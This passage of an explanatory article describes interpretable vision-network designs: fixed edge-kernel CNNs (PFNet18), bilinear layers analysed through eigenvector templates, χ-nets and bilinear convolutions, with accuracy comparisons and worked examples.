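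A first-layer unit is therefore a list of 48 numbers, each attached to a known edge kernel and a known colour. Only eight of the kernels are linearly independent, because some are the negatives of others. The space of all 3 by 3 kernels that sum to zero also has eight dimensions, so the set excludes only the plain average.

Linse and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on six datasets, five times each:

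| Dataset | PFNet18 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers102 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 53.0% | 58.5% |

PFNet18 has 1.46 million weights, about 13% as many as ResNet-18. Its two largest gains came on the datasets with only 20 training images per class, where a network with fewer weights has less capacity to overfit. It did worse on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, but also on the bird dataset, which has about 30.

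Further tests on the flowers separate the effect of the edge shapes from the effect of the smaller size. With 16 frozen random kernels, accuracy was 74.0%, about the same as ResNet-18, so the edge shapes added nearly seven points. Letting the edge kernels change during training gave 80.1%, no better than leaving them fixed. The result also depended on a blur in the skip connections, which keeps fine detail from being missed between the sampled positions. Without the blur, PFNet18 reached only 72.4%.

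In another test, Linse and colleagues removed the ReLU between the fixed kernels and the mixing step, which turns the two steps into one linear filter. The composite kernel then represents that filter exactly, but accuracy on the flower images fell from 80.7% to 75.2%.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes a similar design in which the part that a template leaves out has weights of its own. Every channel passes through ten frozen kernels, which are five patterns *f* and their negatives. If the learned weights on a pattern and its negative are *a* and *b*, and *u* is the pattern's response, then

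$$a\max(u,0)+b\max(-u,0)=\tfrac12(a-b)\,u+\tfrac12(a+b)\,|u|$$

A weight-only template shows the difference *a* − *b* but omits the sum *a* + *b*, which gives the strength of the response that ignores polarity. In the first layer, printing both numbers for each pattern would describe a unit completely, apart from constants. In deeper layers, a reader would again need to know what each channel represents.

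Linse and colleagues made their published pictures using activation maximisation with random transformations, not from the weights alone. For both networks, the pictures showed simple repeating patterns in early layers and parts of objects in later ones. For Caltech101 classes, PFNet18's pictures showed one object with a plausible outline, such as a motorbike with two wheels, a saddle and a handlebar, while ResNet-18's looked more like textures. Linse and colleagues suggest that PFNet18 relies more on shape. But they selected the pictures by hand and judged them by eye, and did not test either network on images with conflicting shape and texture.

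### A product in place of the ReLU

A bilinear layer passes its input through two linear maps and multiplies the results, number by number. If hidden unit *a* has the filters $l_a$ and $r_a$, its output is $(l_a\cdot x)(r_a\cdot x)$. A class score that adds up these outputs with weights $u_a$ is

$$s(x)=\sum_a u_a\,(l_a\cdot x)(r_a\cdot x)=x^\top Q\,x,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_a u_a\big(l_a r_a^\top+r_a l_a^\top\big)$$

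The matrix *Q* has an entry for every pair of pixels. It is symmetric because swapping the two pixels in a pair doesn't change their product, so any antisymmetric part would contribute nothing. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $e_i$ at right angles to each other, which gives

$$s(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to read a layer without running images through it. Each eigenvector is an image-sized template. The score is exactly the sum of the squared inner products between the image and each template, weighted by the eigenvalues. A match therefore raises the score if the template's eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

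For an image of two pixels, take one hidden unit with the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that its output is $x_1x_2$. Then

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the templates are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The unit responds when both pixels are bright, and an edge between them reduces its output. For pixels of 3 and 1, the formula gives 4 − 1 = 3, the product of the two pixels. No single linear template could compute this for every image, because doubling both pixels quadruples the output.

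The squares also make weight-only templates work for the units where they failed earlier. If both filters of a hidden unit are the vertical-edge filter *V*, the output is $(V\cdot x)^2$. The unit responds to edges of either polarity, and its one template is *V* instead of a blank picture. The model of a complex cell that sums the squares of two Gabor filters is also a quadratic form. Its two eigenvalues are equal if the filters have the same length and are at right angles. Any other pair of phases 90° apart is then an equally valid set of templates, so the exact position of the stripes in the picture has no significance.

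Adding a hidden unit that outputs zero on every image cannot change *Q*, though it can change the template of a ReLU network. A product of two linear maps is zero for every image only if one of the filters is zero, in which case the unit adds nothing to *Q*. More generally, two quadratic forms that agree on all images with pixels between 0 and 1 have the same symmetric matrix. An attacker could still change the templates without affecting the output on ordinary digits by adding weights to border pixels that are always black in those digits.

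### What the eigenvectors of a digit classifier look like

Pearce and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output, but no convolutions. For most digits, the strongest positive template showed either a typical example of the digit or one of its curves. For the digit 5, the first two positive templates matched the top stroke at different positions, and the next two matched the lower part. Negative templates often showed features that would turn the digit into another, such as a stroke that makes a 4 into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the templates were mostly local edges, including those of the gap between trouser legs.

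These pictures are eigenvectors of the embedded image, mapped back to pixels through the embedding weights. The sum of squares stays exact, but a different embedding could produce the same scores with different pictures. Calculating the eigenvectors directly in pixel space would remove this ambiguity.

In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, used as templates, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The full network reached 98.05% accuracy, or 98.34% when trained with random noise added to the input of every layer. Without noise, the templates had large weights near the border of the image, where digits rarely have any ink. Noise removed these weights, and weight decay made the pictures smoother still. Both sets of pictures are derived exactly from the weights, so the untidy templates correctly reveal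 the network's overfitting, and getting clean ones depends on how the network is trained.

Two experiments tested the templates against the network's behaviour. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network to decide whether an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, a task with a known answer. One eigenvector recovered the rule and was enough to perform the task. They also used the eigenvectors to calculate a faint pattern that pushes a network towards classifying digits as a 3, without running the network or searching. Adding this pattern to test images reduced accuracy more than adding a shuffled copy did.

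An exact template can still mislead when read alone. In the earlier paper, the strongest positive template for the digit 1 responded most to images of a 4. Another template, with a negative eigenvalue, detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image and probably cancels that response. A single eigenvector can also contain two patterns, one in its positive weights and one in its negative weights, because squaring removes the sign of the response. One template for the digit 1 combined two slants in this way. Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to each other, even if the patterns the network uses are not.

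### More layers, and convolutions

Stacking bilinear layers keeps the formula exact but soon makes it unreadable. Two layers produce products of four pixel values, and three produce products of eight. Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer digit network by treating each second-layer eigenvector as an output of the first layer and finding the eigenvectors for that output. With 300 dimensions per layer, this gives up to 90,000 templates for each digit, and they concede that the number grows exponentially with depth.

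Dooms and colleagues avoid the explosion by simplifying all the layers together. Their χ-nets add a constant input of 1 to each bilinear layer, so that the layer can compute linear terms as well as products of two inputs. An algorithm then rotates the hidden dimensions to sort them by their importance to the whole network and drops the least important. In a three-layer network trained on images of house numbers, it could drop about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. The remaining first-layer templates included local edge detectors and rough digits.

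In the first two layers of this network, about 90% of the weight (measured by the norm) was in terms that involve the constant, so these layers were nearly linear. Dooms and colleagues therefore traced the last layer's eigenvectors back to pixels through the linear terms alone, and got clear digits. This is also an approximation, similar to holding every ReLU gate open, but here the size of the omitted terms is known. The norm does not measure how much those terms contribute on real photographs.

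They describe the accuracy as equal to that of a ReLU network, but their own figures show a small gap at every depth:

| Number of layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Two | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| Three | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Four | 86.5% | 88.0% |

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) use convolutional layers that multiply the outputs of two filters at every position. The same derivation applies to each patch of the input, and the eigenvectors become filters, which they call eigenfilters. In the first layer of a colour network with 3 by 3 filters, each output would have 27 eigenfilters, and all of them could be displayed as tiny colour pictures. In later layers, each eigenfilter has one slice per input channel, so it is no easier to display than an ordinary deep filter. The network also keeps its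 max pooling, which prevents an exact formula starting from the pixels.

Oozeer and colleagues trained agents to play four simple video games and found that the bilinear version did as well as a ReLU version, or slightly better. To see how much of each layer mattered, they kept only the two strongest eigenfilters per output channel, and a maze-solving agent performed as well as before. This result was guaranteed, because one channel multiplies just two filters, *l* and *r*, so its matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(*l* · *r* ± ‖*l*‖‖*r*‖), and keeping two eigenfilters discards nothing. Combinations of channels have more nonzero eigenvalues. For one such combination, related to the position of a piece of cheese in the maze, the strongest positive eigenfilter responded most at the cheese.

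### The scale of the tests

All the designs tested on ImageNet keep their usual nonlinearities, and the image classifiers that remove the ReLU have been tested only on digits and small pictures of clothing. In the largest test with frozen kernels, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny for 300 epochs with eight idealised kernels.

| Design | Largest image test | Accuracy | Standard version |
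|---|---|---|---|
| Placed parts | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| Eight frozen idealised kernels | ImageNet, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| Sixteen fixed edge kernels | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Bilinear, four layers | House numbers | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Bilinear convolutions | Four video games | Similar game scores | – |

Bilinear layers have been used at a much larger scale in language models. Pearce and colleagues trained some with up to 335 million weights, and converted an existing model with 1.1 billion weights by gradually removing the nonlinearity from its gated layers, with a small loss of quality. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, still presents the bilinear layer as an example of a component that can be analysed exactly from its weights. But the eigenvectors explain a chosen output, and a hidden layer of a deep model has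 no predefined outputs like the ten digits. Pearce and colleagues took the outputs for these layers from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations, so in deep models the method again depends on data.
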